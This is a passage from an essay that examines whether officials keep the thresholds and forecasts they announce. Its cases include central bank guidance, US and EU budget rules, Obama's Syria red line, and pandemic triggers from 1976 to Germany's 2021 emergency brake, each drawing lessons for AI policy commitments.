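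That is mostly fair, but the board did not apply its test exactly as described. In March 2021 the governor had said that wages would probably need to grow by more than 3 percent a year. When the board raised the rate, the latest official figure for wage growth was 2.3 percent, and the board relied partly on what businesses told it about pay. Inflation had also risen above the 2 to 3 percent band, so it wasn't literally "sustainably within" it. With inflation at 5.1 percent, few people would have wanted the board to wait for the exact conditions. The bank now thinks that it should have left out wages and the word "sustainably".

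According to the review, the board kept repeating the date because it was trying to insure the economy against a disaster. It did not say publicly what it would do if the economy did better than expected. It considered describing the uncertainty more fully but feared that this would "muddy" the message. The bank concedes that it should have given more thought to a strong recovery. The board had concentrated on one kind of result, much like the people in the experiment with coloured balls who imagined only one possible result and were the least accurate.

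The date was harder to drop because the bank had also promised to hold down the yield on three-year government bonds. Investors would have stopped believing in this target if the bank had hinted at an earlier rate rise. By early 2021 investors had begun to price in some chance of a rise before 2024. When the bank abandoned the bond target in November 2021, it said its central scenario was still no rise before 2024, but it raised the rate six months later.

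An official can get into the same position with an AI policy. If her government has told investors that it expects no restrictions on AI models for three years, and they have built data centres on that basis, she can't easily say that new evidence has changed her forecast, and she may keep repeating it after she has stopped believing it.

### Other countries' forecasts

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, publishes a forecast of its own interest rate for about three years ahead. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's review, the Riksbank still expected in February 2022 that its first rate rise would come in 2024. It raised the rate that April. Russia had invaded Ukraine in the meantime, and Swedish inflation had passed 6 percent, so the economy again explains much of the forecast error. But inflation was already well above the 2 percent target in February, and the Riksbank brought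 its first rise forward by about two years in less than three months. It had probably underestimated how strongly it would react to a few more bad figures.

The Bank of Canada did somewhat better by updating its forecast. In October 2020 it expected the conditions for raising its rate to be met in 2023. By April 2021 it had moved this forward to the second half of 2022, and it raised the rate in March 2022. New Zealand's central bank made a shorter and firmer promise in March 2020, to hold its rate at 0.25 percent for at least a year. The shorter period left less time for conditions to change and make the promise a mistake. The bank kept its promise and didn't raise the rate until October 2021.

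### How well do officials know themselves?

These cases come from two unusual periods, and forecasts that went well rarely get long reviews. Over the longer run, officials' rate forecasts compare well with other people's. In *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, Engstrom (2026) found that the Federal Reserve's projections had smaller errors at many horizons than surveys of forecasters, statistical models and several measures based on market prices. But the projections go out of date between quarterly updates.

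*Should we believe central banks’ interest rate forecasts?*, from the consultancy Capital Economics, is more critical, describing such forecasts as very unreliable beyond three to six months. Both assessments can be right, because the best available forecast may still be a bad one. Officials also have an unfair advantage over other forecasters, because they set the rates being forecast.

Mirkov and Natvik's *Announcements of Interest Rate Forecasts* (2016) studied the central banks of New Zealand and Norway, which have published rate forecasts the longest. The banks' past forecasts helped to explain their later decisions, even after allowing for the economic conditions that usually drive rates. Officials seem to have been reluctant to depart from what they had published. If so, publishing a forecast helps to make it come true, and officials are worse at predicting their own decisions than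 the accuracy of their forecasts suggests.

Officials who publish what they expect to do about a dangerous AI model may be more likely to do it, but they may also stick to the plan after it has become a bad one. *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse* (Steil and Schuster, 2026) argues that interest-rate forecasts give Fed officials a reason to vote for what they predicted, even when newer figures have discredited it.

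The Chicago Fed's *How Do Market Expectations React to the FOMC Dot Plot?* (2026) comes closer to separating the two kinds of error. It examined what investors learned from the dots between 2015 and 2026. When the median dot was 0.25 percentage points higher than expected, investors raised their forecast by only about 0.05 points that day. The effect barely changed when the researchers accounted for surprises in the officials' growth and inflation forecasts. So investors were learning mainly how officials would respond to the economy, rather than what they expected the economy to do.

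The researchers also estimated that when a forecast for two years ahead was 0.25 points higher than expected, the actual rate ended up about 0.18 points higher than people had expected before the forecast. So on average, officials delivered about 70 percent of the change they had signalled. The estimate is very uncertain, but it suggests that the dots contain information about officials' future behaviour and that investors were right not to take them at face value.

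A dot also reflects what an official thinks the committee ought to do, which may not be what she expects it to do. The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) explains that each official bases the projections on her or his own view of *appropriate* policy. Steil and Schuster notice a similar problem with the median inflation projection, which is almost always very close to the 2 percent target two or three years out and so looks more like a statement of intent than an estimate. An AI official who answers "we would restrict the model" may also be saying what she thinks should happen, without realising that she isn't predicting what will.

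### Guidance in 2025 and 2026

Most of these banks now promise less. The Reserve Bank of Australia decided in 2022 that its guidance would usually be short-term and in words, and that it would not publish a forecast of its own rate, though it kept the option of stronger guidance in emergencies. In 2025 the Bank of England described its approach to cutting rates as "gradual and careful" but gave no threshold. Norway and New Zealand have kept their published forecasts, and Capital Economics expected both central banks to cut rates faster or further than those forecasts showed.

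The largest change has been at the Federal Reserve. In June 2026 its new chair, Kevin Warsh, removed forward guidance from the committee's statement and declined to submit an interest-rate projection (a "dot"), though his 18 colleagues submitted theirs. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reports that Warsh has long believed guidance locks policymakers into a path without enough regard for new data. Many of his colleagues think greater openness has made their policy more effective.

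Among the officials who did submit forecasts, the median forecast for the interest rate at the end of 2026 rose from 3.4 percent in March to 3.8 percent in June, according to investingLive (2026), which meant that they no longer expected a rate cut. A war with Iran had pushed up energy prices, and their median forecast of inflation for the year had risen from 2.7 to 3.6 percent. In September the committee raised the rate by a quarter of a point, to between 3.75 and 4 percent.

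Federal Reserve officials dropped their March forecast within three months, which counts against Warsh's claim that guidance locks officials in. Warsh himself remarked, in the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference* (2026), that his colleagues had submitted their dots (individual rate forecasts) in pencil, "those kinds with the big erasers". Australia's experience supports his view better. Its central bank had tied a second policy to the date in its guidance, and the governor had repeated that date for a year, which made it much harder to abandon than an anonymous dot.

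Warsh also wants investors to watch the economy instead of the Federal Reserve, so that officials can learn something new from market prices. That may improve decisions, but it will make the officials harder to score. The dot plot was already a poor tool for scoring them because, as Saphir notes, it doesn't show how each official's views on jobs and inflation affect her rate forecast. Under Bernanke, the committee experimented with a shared forecast and a set of alternative scenarios. If officials published the rate they would set in each scenario, outsiders could find the scenario closest to what happened and check whether officials had set the rate they said they would.

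## Do rules that politicians set for themselves hold?

Politicians who doubt their future resolve sometimes write their promises into law, because a law is harder to drop than a central bank's guidance, which the bank can abandon at its next meeting. The usual comparison is again to Odysseus, or Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast as his ship passed the Sirens. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of precommitment in a 1979 book and extended it, with some caution, to constitutions.

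Elster later took much of this back. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind. Seip had objected that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are mainly self-binding. He points out that Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

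The majority that sets a rule for a legislature can usually undo it. Budget law is the best place to see how often this happens, because there is a record of each limit, the result and the date of any change to the rule.

### Deficit limits that moved

By 1985 the US federal deficit was about 5 percent of GDP. The Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act set yearly deficit limits that fell to zero in 1991. If officials forecast a deficit above the limit (by more than $10 billion in most years), the president had to make across-the-board spending cuts, known as a sequester, with half coming from defence. The rule was close to a true trigger, although Congress could suspend it in a war or a recession.

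The table compares the limits, from the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011), with the actual deficits published by the American Presidency Project. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Limit set in 1985 | Limit set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
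| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |
| 1992 | – | 28 | 290 |
| 1993 | – | 0 | 255 |

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set yearly limits on the federal deficit, and the government missed them every year. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down the law's procedure for automatic spending cuts because it let an official who answered to Congress determine the cuts. When Congress repaired the procedure in 1987, it also raised the deficit limits and postponed the deadline for a balanced budget by two years.

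The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings law applied its test to a forecast of the deficit, so large deficits did not lead to large cuts. Officials estimated the coming year's deficit around the time the year began, and nothing happened if the actual deficit turned out higher. Lawmakers could pass the test by using optimistic economic assumptions or by moving spending into the current year, according to *Agreement May Uncork Dilemma of the Deficit* in the *Los Angeles Times*. *Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Is a Success*, in the *Christian Science Monitor*, gave the example of a military payday that was moved from October 1, 1989 to September 30, the last day of the old budget year. Senator Ernest Hollings told the *Los Angeles Times* (1989) that Congress was using his own law as "a shield to hide behind".

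A company that must act when its tests show a dangerous capability has a similar opportunity, because it can choose the test. It may formally comply with its policy while the danger the policy was meant to limit grows.

The law eventually forced a decision. In October 1990 the White House budget office forecast a deficit of $147 billion for the coming year, against a limit of $64 billion. The sequester would have cut the defence programmes it covered by 35 percent and the other programmes it covered by 32 percent. President George H. W. Bush and Congress instead agreed on a plan to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, for which Bush gave up his pledge of "no new taxes". Phil Gramm, another of the law's sponsors, later said that the threat had always been meant to force a compromise. By that standard the law worked in 1990, although the same agreement replaced its limits.

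### Rules about what lawmakers control

The 1990 rules capped the spending that Congress approves each year and required lawmakers to offset the cost of any new tax cut or benefit. They largely ignored changes in the deficit that came from the economy. Forecasters in 1990 expected a 1993 deficit of $170 billion. The actual deficit was $255 billion, and *Budget Reconciliation*, from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the economy was the main reason for the difference. Lawmakers had therefore not broken the rules and did not have to rewrite them.

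These budget rules lasted most of a decade but stopped constraining Congress after 1998, when the budget moved into surplus and the case for restraint seemed weaker. Congress first exempted more spending by labelling it an emergency, then raised the caps to match what it was spending. In December 2002 it reset the running total of costs from unpaid-for laws to zero. *US Experience with Federal Budget Rules* (Auerbach, 2009) concludes that American budget rules stop operating once they are too far from what most politicians want.

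Auerbach tested whether the rules changed what Congress did or only described what it would have done anyway, by looking for side effects that a general mood of thrift wouldn't produce. Under the 1985 law, non-defence spending tended to be higher the year after the budget balance improved, as one would expect if lawmakers were spending up to a fixed deficit limit. That link disappeared under the 1990 caps and returned after they lapsed. These patterns fit the view that the rules changed behaviour while they lasted, but each period covers only four to eight years, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

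### Cuts that were meant to be unthinkable

In 2011 Congress again threatened itself with automatic spending cuts. It set up a bipartisan committee to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings. If Congress did not enact a bill from the committee saving at least $1.2 trillion, spending would be cut by about $109 billion a year for nine years, split evenly between defence and everything else. The White House budget office said this mechanism was "never intended to be implemented" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033*, 2026).

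The lawmakers who voted for the Budget Control Act of 2011 were in effect forecasting that they would compromise to avoid its automatic spending cuts. They were wrong, because the committee responsible for negotiating an alternative failed to agree on a plan. The cuts began in March 2013, after Congress had delayed them by two months and reduced the first year's cuts by $24 billion.

The size of the threat may explain why it worked in 1990 and failed in 2013. The cuts threatened in 1990 would have taken about a third of the spending they covered. The 2013 cuts took between 5 and 8 percent from most of the affected programmes, which was unpleasant but bearable. The two parties were also further apart by then, so a bigger threat might have failed too.

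Congress then loosened the spending limits four times. The table shows the combined defence and non-defence limits for four of the years, in billions of dollars, calculated from the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Original limit | After the automatic cut | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,066 | 973 | 1,012 |
| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,015 | 1,066 |
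| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 |
| 2020 | 1,208 | 1,120 | 1,288 |

From 2014 to 2017 lawmakers restored a little over a third of the automatic cut. From 2018 they restored all of it and went well above the limits they had first agreed. The law still restrained spending in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011 as Amended*, written before the 2018 increase, put capped spending 9.7 percent below its 2011 level after inflation. This overstates some of the restraint, because spending on wars and emergencies did not count towards the caps. By mid-2019, spending through such exceptions had reached about $891 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exceptions to the Budget Control Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* (2019).

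The 2011 law's automatic cuts to benefit programmes have fared quite differently, running every year since 2013 except for a break during the pandemic for Medicare, the health programme for older people. Congress has extended the cuts ten times, and they now continue until 2032 for most of the programmes. They are fairly easy to tolerate because about three-quarters of benefit spending is exempt and Medicare loses only 2 percent. Extending them is also convenient because each extension counts as a saving in a distant year, which lawmakers can use to offset higher spending now. This is another example of time inconsistency, since Congress is again putting off restraint until later.

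### The rule that nobody has broken

A 2010 law revived the pay-as-you-go rule. The White House budget office keeps a running total of what new tax and benefit laws add to the deficit. If the total shows a debit at the end of a session of Congress, the president must order spending cuts large enough to remove it.

No president has ever had to order the automatic spending cuts required by the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act, even though Congress has passed many laws that increased the deficit. Congress avoided the cuts by keeping costs off the running total that triggers them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), 82 laws between 2010 and 2025 excluded some or all of their costs, often through a clause in the law. Another five provisions reset the total to zero. Altogether, Congress kept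 about $12 trillion off the five-year version of the total.

The most recent reset was also the largest. In August 2025 the Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimated that the year's tax and spending law would require $415 billion of cuts in 2026 unless Congress stepped in. Most programmes are exempt, so the government could not have cut that much. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *OMB Confirms Congressional Punt on PAYGO* put the likely cuts at up to $200 billion. On November 12, 2025, Congress set the balance to zero in a law that also ended a 42-day lapse in government funding (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026*, 2025). Few members had to defend the reset on its own. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (2026) reported that there was no debit and that no cuts were required. A spending law for 2026 then excluded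 its own costs from the balance in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

On paper, Congress has a perfect record of compliance, because it changes the measurement whenever the threshold is about to be crossed. Anyone scoring AI policies should check whether governments do the same. A government could truthfully report that it had imposed every safeguard its rules required, even if it had redefined the dangerous capability each time a model was about to show it.

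Congress is also easy to predict from this record. A forecast that it would avoid the cuts, whatever the law said, would have been right every year.

### Europe's deficit limit

An outside enforcer might do better. Countries that share the euro agreed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP, and Germany had pressed for a pact that could lead to fines for countries that broke this limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, was to judge each case, but the member countries' finance ministers had to vote on every important step.

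By 2003 France and Germany both had deficits of about 4 percent of GDP. The Commission proposed moving each country a step closer to sanctions. On November 25 the proposals failed to win enough votes, and ministers put the procedure on hold. Each country could vote on the other's case but not its own. The EU's highest court later ruled that ministers could decline to adopt the Commission's proposals but could not suspend the procedure in a way the rules did not provide for. In 2005 governments revised the pact to allow more exceptions and longer deadlines.

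Seip's remark fits Germany's part fairly well. Its government designed the rule with other countries' deficits in mind, and probably gave little thought to how it would respond if its own deficit were too large. Something similar could happen to a country that champions international limits on AI while a rival is ahead, and then takes the lead.

Governments often break the rules they set for themselves, but the rules can still be useful. In a 2015 study of 23 national fiscal rules in 11 EU countries, Wolf Heinrich Reuter found that governments complied in only about half of the years. Yet after a country adopted a rule, the deficit, debt or spending figure it covered tended to move towards the limit, even if the government kept missing it. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found in 2018 that the EU's deficit limit of 3 percent of GDP had made both large deficits and surpluses rarer.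 It is hard to prove that the rules caused these changes, since a government that adopts a rule may already want to borrow less. If they did, counting only how often governments comply misses much of the rules' effect. Similarly, a rule on AI may lead a government to impose a better safeguard than it otherwise would have, even if the safeguard comes late and is weaker than the rule required.

### A red line in Syria

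Political leaders also bind themselves by speaking in public. On August 20, 2012, President Barack Obama said that "a red line for us" in Syria's civil war would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He did not say what he would do in response, but many people took this as a promise of military action.

The first evidence was ambiguous. By June 2013 the White House had concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and it increased its support for the rebels in response. Then, on August 21, a sarin attack on the suburbs of Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the US government's estimate, and hardly anyone could deny that this crossed the line.

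Obama prepared to strike Syria. On August 29 the British parliament voted against taking part, and two days later Obama announced that he had decided on military action but would first ask Congress for approval. Approval looked unlikely, and a Pew poll found 29 percent of Americans in favour of air strikes and 48 percent against. In September the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons instead, and Congress never held a final vote. By the following summer Syria had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had kept some, and in April 2017 its forces used sarin again. Within days President Donald Trump, who had made no such promise, fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base.

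People still disagree about whether Obama broke his word. The threat of force probably helped bring about the agreement, which removed far more chemical weapons than air strikes could have. But his 2012 statement was a poor forecast of what he would do. He noticed and believed the evidence, but became less willing to act once he faced a reluctant ally, a sceptical public and the chance of another long war. In 2016 he said he was proud of having held back, so he evidently thought his later judgement was better than the one people had read into his earlier words.

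### The price of backing down

Political scientists have a theory of why leaders might keep such promises against their wishes. James Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down pays a price at home, which he called an audience cost. Let v be how much she values carrying out the threat compared with dropping it, leaving her reputation aside, and let a be the audience cost. She carries out the threat if:

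v + a > 0

Under pressure, the official came to value enforcing her own rule at −5. She still wouldn't enforce it if the reputational penalty for breaking it were 3, but she would if the penalty were 6. If other governments know that the penalty is large, they will also take her threats more seriously.

In a 2007 study, Michael Tomz tested whether Americans disapprove of presidents who make empty threats. He asked American adults about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. In one version the president stayed out from the start, and in another he threatened to intervene and then did not. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the threat, although the invaded country got no help either way.

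In 2016, Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger added a version to Tomz's experiment in which the president carried out the threat. They found that part of the disapproval was for making a threat in the first place, so Tomz's comparison overstates how much people mind inconsistency. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found in 2012 that a president lost much less support for backing down if he explained that new information had changed his mind. People in all these studies were reacting to an imagined president, so they may have overstated their outrage, like those who only imagined the racist remark.

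The historical evidence is weaker still. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. Syria fits both points. One reply is that the leaders whom voters would punish most for backing down avoid making threats they may not keep, so historians seldom see the punishment. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test outside experiments.

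Levendusky and Horowitz's result matters most for AI policy because an official who backs down from restricting a model will nearly always have new information to cite, such as a flaw in the test or a promising new safeguard. Sometimes that information will justify her decision, but voters can rarely tell whether it does, so she can expect to lose little support.

### Small cuts happened and large ones did not

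Politicians have now faced large automatic cuts under American law often enough for a rough comparison. The table uses Keith's *Budget Sequesters* (2004) for the years before 1991.

| Fiscal year | Cut the law required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 4–5% | Took effect in full |
| 1988 | 9–11% | Replaced by a budget deal after two months |
| 1990 | 4–5% | Reduced by about 70% |
| 1991 | 32–35% | Replaced by a deal and new rules |
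| 2013 | 5–8%, Medicare 2% | Began late and smaller, then partly relaxed |
| 2026 | $415 billion | Cancelled in advance |

Lawmakers accepted cuts of a few percent more readily than cuts that would have transformed whole programmes, although six cases can't establish much and 1990 doesn't fit neatly. Such threats are therefore hard to design. A mild penalty may not frighten politicians into a compromise, because they will let it happen. They may work hard to avoid a severe one, but they can do that by abolishing the penalty instead of compromising.

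Whether politicians could escape a rule without anyone else's consent mattered more than whether its cuts were automatic. The pay-as-you-go cuts and the Medicare cut both happen unless Congress passes a law to stop them, yet Congress has cancelled the pay-as-you-go cuts every time and extended the Medicare cut. The cuts of March 2013 went ahead largely because neither party would accept the other's terms for cancelling them. Nearly all US states require a balanced budget of some kind, often in a constitution that legislators can't change by an ordinary vote, and Auerbach reports that states respond strongly when their budgets go wrong. The US Senate needed 60 of its 100 votes to override a rule against raising deficits in the distant future. President George W. Bush's supporters weren't sure of having those votes in 2001, so they wrote his tax cut to expire within ten years, which obeyed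 the rule but hardly served its purpose.

For AI, the comparison suggests that officials will keep a rule requiring an extra test or a modest delay more reliably than one that takes a leading model off the market, which is closer to the 1991 cut. If a model crossed the threshold, the most likely result would be a hurried negotiation between the government and the company, and neither the rule nor the officials' forecasts would be much help in predicting the outcome.

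## What did officials do when pandemic thresholds were crossed?

Pandemics test forecasts of officials' responses sooner than budgets do. Health officials publish new counts every day, an outbreak can cross a threshold within weeks of someone setting it, and the date officials act is usually on record. The table compares six cases. WHO is the World Health Organization, the United Nations health agency.

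| Case | Stated in advance | Threshold crossed | What officials did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 2009 | WHO declares phase 6 once the virus spreads in communities in two world regions | Arguably May 2009 | WHO declared phase 6 on June 11 | Some weeks |
| Covid-19 alarm, 2020 | WHO declares an emergency if an outbreak meets legal criteria | About January 22 | WHO declared it on January 30; many governments acted only in March | 8 days, then about 6 weeks |
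| German states' brake, 2021 | Lockdown returns above 100 weekly cases per 100,000 people | March 21, nationally | Some states complied and others made exceptions | Days to weeks |
| German federal brake, 2021 | Much the same, by federal law | Already crossed in many districts | Restrictions began on April 24 | 2 days |
| New York schools, 2020 | Schools close if 3% of tests are positive | November 18 | The city closed them, then dropped the rule | 1 day |
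| World Bank pandemic bonds, 2020 | Poor countries get money if an outbreak passes several tests | March 31 | The bank allocated the money on April 27 | 27 days |

These cases are not a fair sample, because inquiries follow disasters and disputes. A district that acts within days of crossing a threshold rarely gets a long report. The cases can show how responses go wrong, but not how often.

### A vaccination programme with no stopping point

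Officials can also do too much. In February 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught an influenza virus that normally infects pigs, and one of about a dozen known patients died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and hardly anyone under 50 was immune to it. On March 10 the government's vaccine advisers met under David Sencer, the head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC).

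*Sencer Decides*, a chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's (1978) history of the episode, reconstructs the meeting from interviews. Most of the advisers privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent, but nobody argued for a number aloud. Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked at what point the government should switch from preparing to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine, and got no answer.

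Sencer and his staff had rejected stockpiling the vaccine the day before, because it took two weeks to protect people and influenza could spread through a city and travel on by air in that time. A colleague also warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator. Sencer's memo to his superiors called the situation "go or no go". Manufacturers did have only about two weeks to order the eggs in which they grow the vaccine. That deadline applied only to making the vaccine, but Sencer also applied it to the separate decision to inject 213 million people.

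The experts had their own reasons not to say what would change their minds. According to Neustadt and Fineberg's *Reflections* chapter, the experts thought it unprofessional to put numbers on a judgement they could not support with laboratory evidence. Giving details would also have started arguments. One adviser might expect a mild pandemic and another might fear a severe but unlikely one, and both could support vaccination as long as they did not have to explain why.

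By July there had been no further outbreak anywhere. President Gerald Ford asked whether anything had changed, and his senior health official replied that a pandemic was still possible, with its probability "unknown". Most specialists thought the odds were dropping every week, but an unknown probability can't drop. Had the advisers started with 10 percent, and judged each quiet month half as likely if a pandemic was coming as if it wasn't, four quiet months would have cut their estimate to below 1 percent:

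odds = 1/9 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/144, or about 0.7%

Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and in December the government suspended vaccination because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis.

Neustadt and Fineberg think Sencer could have ordered the vaccine but made its use depend on a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics told them that health services could have planned and vaccinated within two months of that trigger. This approach is easier to recommend now that the virus has disappeared, and two months might have been too slow for a fast pandemic. Making the vaccine was a reasonable precaution even if the chance of a pandemic was only 2 percent. The mistake was to leave Ford without any result that would count as a reason to stop.

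### WHO's two alarms

In 2009, WHO's threshold for a pandemic was Phase 6 of a six-phase scale. Phase 6 required sustained community spread in at least two countries in one WHO region and in another country in a different region. The scale measured how widely a virus had spread, not how ill it made people.

A new influenza virus, H1N1, probably met WHO's definition of a pandemic in May 2009. Several governments, including Britain's and Japan's, urged WHO to consider severity before declaring one, and it waited until June 11. In several European countries, the declaration activated vaccine contracts that governments had signed with a deadlier disease in mind. Most infections turned out to be mild, and governments were left with millions of unused doses.

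Critics accused WHO of having removed severity from its pandemic guidelines that April, which WHO denied, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010). Harvey Fineberg, who co-wrote the study of the 1976 swine flu program, led an outside review. It defended WHO against the charge that it had overstated the threat but recommended several changes, according to CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* (2011). Fineberg later wrote, in an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Emerging Viral Diseases* (2015), that the pandemic phases were needlessly complex and that WHO had lacked a consistent measure of severity.

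WHO did roughly what it had said it would do. The bad forecasts came from the governments that had tied their spending to phase 6 without asking whether they would still want the vaccine in a mild pandemic.

Critics complained that WHO's 2020 alarm over the new coronavirus had achieved too little. WHO's strongest legal alarm is a "public health emergency of international concern". An outbreak qualifies as a potential emergency if it meets two of four conditions, such as a serious effect on public health or a significant risk of international spread. WHO's advisers met on January 22 and 23, 2020, and were split over whether the coronavirus was such an emergency. They met again a week later, and the director-general declared one on January 30, when 18 countries outside China had a total of 98 known cases.

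The advisers said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found cases early, isolated them and traced their contacts. Most countries did little before March 11, when WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. By then there were 118,000 cases in 114 countries. *COVID-19* (2021), a review of the world's handling of the disease by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, called February 2020 "a lost month" and found that a "strikingly large number" of countries took concerted action only after WHO used the word "pandemic".

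Under WHO's rules, the emergency declaration in January had force, but the word "pandemic" did not. By March, many governments also had local outbreaks and filling hospitals, which would have led them to act whatever WHO said, so their response then doesn't show that they were reacting to the word. The January declaration also committed governments to almost no action. It triggered advice, and WHO's rules put more emphasis on avoiding measures such as travel restrictions than on what governments should do.

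The Panel judged that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by January 22, so WHO lost about a week and governments lost about six more. Its companion report, *How outbreak became pandemic* (2021), warns that it is tempting in hindsight to call the right decision at each stage "obvious". The Panel is less cautious in its main report, where it calls it "glaringly obvious" that February was lost. There is good support for that judgment, because WHO's advisers had recommended most of the missing measures at the time.

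### Britain's lost month

The British government had not published a number of cases at which it would order people to stay at home, so officials decided as they went. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (November 2025) called the response of the country's four governments often "too little, too late". It also concluded that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what those governments had done and failed to do earlier.

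Like the Panel, the inquiry called February 2020 a lost month. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, chaired none of the government's emergency meetings in that period, and activity slowed during the school holiday, according to Social Care Today's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The government issued advice on March 16 and ordered a lockdown on March 23. The inquiry estimated that a lockdown on March 16 would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48 percent, or about 23,000, according to Tanner's *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (2025).

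A week's delay matters so much because infections multiply. If cases double every three and a half days, a government that waits seven days faces four times as many. So an official can correctly forecast that she will act but get most of the outcome wrong if she misjudges the timing by a week.

Johnson called the report "hopelessly incoherent", though he said he remained full of regret for what his government got wrong (Arab News, *UK ex-PM Boris Johnson hits back at ‘incoherent’ Covid inquiry report*, 2025). He thought the inquiry seemed to want more lockdowns just when the rest of the world had decided they were "probably wildly overdone" (Radio Royal, *Boris Johnson rejects muddled COVID inquiry report*). Michael Gove, a minister at the time, apologised for mistakes but defended the culture in Johnson's office, which the inquiry had called toxic and chaotic (Newswav, *Covid inquiry latest*).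 People were already disputing the figure of 23,000 because it came from modelling (The Spectator Australia, *Covid report*, 2025).

The objection to the modelling is partly fair, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Britain had locked down a week earlier, and modellers have to assume how far people would have stayed at home without an order. The charge of incoherence is weaker, because someone can consistently believe that mild measures in February might have made a lockdown unnecessary and that, without those measures, a lockdown should have come sooner.

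### Germany's emergency brake

Germany tried nearly the same rule twice within two months, first as a promise by its states and then as federal law.

On March 3, 2021, Chancellor Angela Merkel and the leaders of the 16 states agreed to start lifting a winter lockdown. Incidence, the number of new cases per 100,000 people in seven days, was about 65 nationally and had begun to rise as new variants spread. States could reopen shops, museums and outdoor restaurants in steps, some of which were allowed at any stable or falling incidence below 100. The Bundesregierung's *Videoschaltkonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2021), the text of the agreement, also contains the *Notbremse*, or emergency brake. If incidence in a state or region rose above 100 on three days in a row, the rules in force until March 7 would return from the second working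 day afterwards.

The brake probably made the agreement possible. Leaders who feared a new wave could accept the reopening because the brake would reverse it, and leaders who expected testing and vaccines to prevent a wave could accept the brake because it might never be needed. If-then commitments for AI are easy to agree on for the same reason.

The brake was worded as a trigger that would bring the old rules back into force, but the leaders' meeting could not make law. Each of the 16 state governments still had to decide whether to write the brake into its own regulations.

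National incidence passed 100 on March 21, 18 days after the agreement. The leaders met the next day and repeated that states must apply the brake consistently, according to the Bundesregierung's *Videokonferenz der Bundeskanzlerin mit den Regierungschefinnen und Regierungschefs der Länder* (2021). Several states did not do so. Business Recorder's *Merkel urges errant German states to stick to virus plan* reports that the small state of Saarland planned to open leisure, sports and entertainment venues after Easter to anyone with a negative test. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, was also using rapid tests to allow more activities, according to the Duitsland Instituut's *Merkel roept deelstaten op tot strenge maatregelen* (2021).

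On March 28 Merkel complained on television that the brake was "not respected everywhere" and insisted that places above 100 had no leeway (DW's *German states must do more to fight virus, Merkel says* (2021)). She singled out Armin Laschet, who led both North Rhine-Westphalia and her party. He replied that every state leader was taking the matter "very seriously" and had chosen measures suited to their state, according to The Local.

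Everyone in this quarrel knew the figures, and nobody disputed them. Laschet said that everyone wanted infections to fall. But the leaders no longer agreed that closing things was the right response. Those against it could cite the March agreement, which described widespread rapid testing as a reason to allow reopening at an incidence above 50. A state leader could reason that if tests made 50 tolerable, they might do the same for 100. But the leaders had already counted on tests when they chose 100 as the point at which to close again, so tests were not new information in late March.

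The federal government then took over the decision. The governing coalition said in a question-and-answer sheet, published by the member of parliament Silvia Breher (2021), that a federal law was necessary because not all states had carried out the agreed measures. The bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 19/28444*) proposed a binding national brake at 100. Parliament passed it in April. The table compares the two versions.

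| | States' brake | Federal brake |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Above 100 on three days in a row | The same |
| Area | State or region | Rural district or city |
| Who had to decide | Each state government | Nobody |
| Start | Second working day afterwards | Day after next |
| Measures | Return to the winter rules | Contact limits, shop closures and a night curfew |
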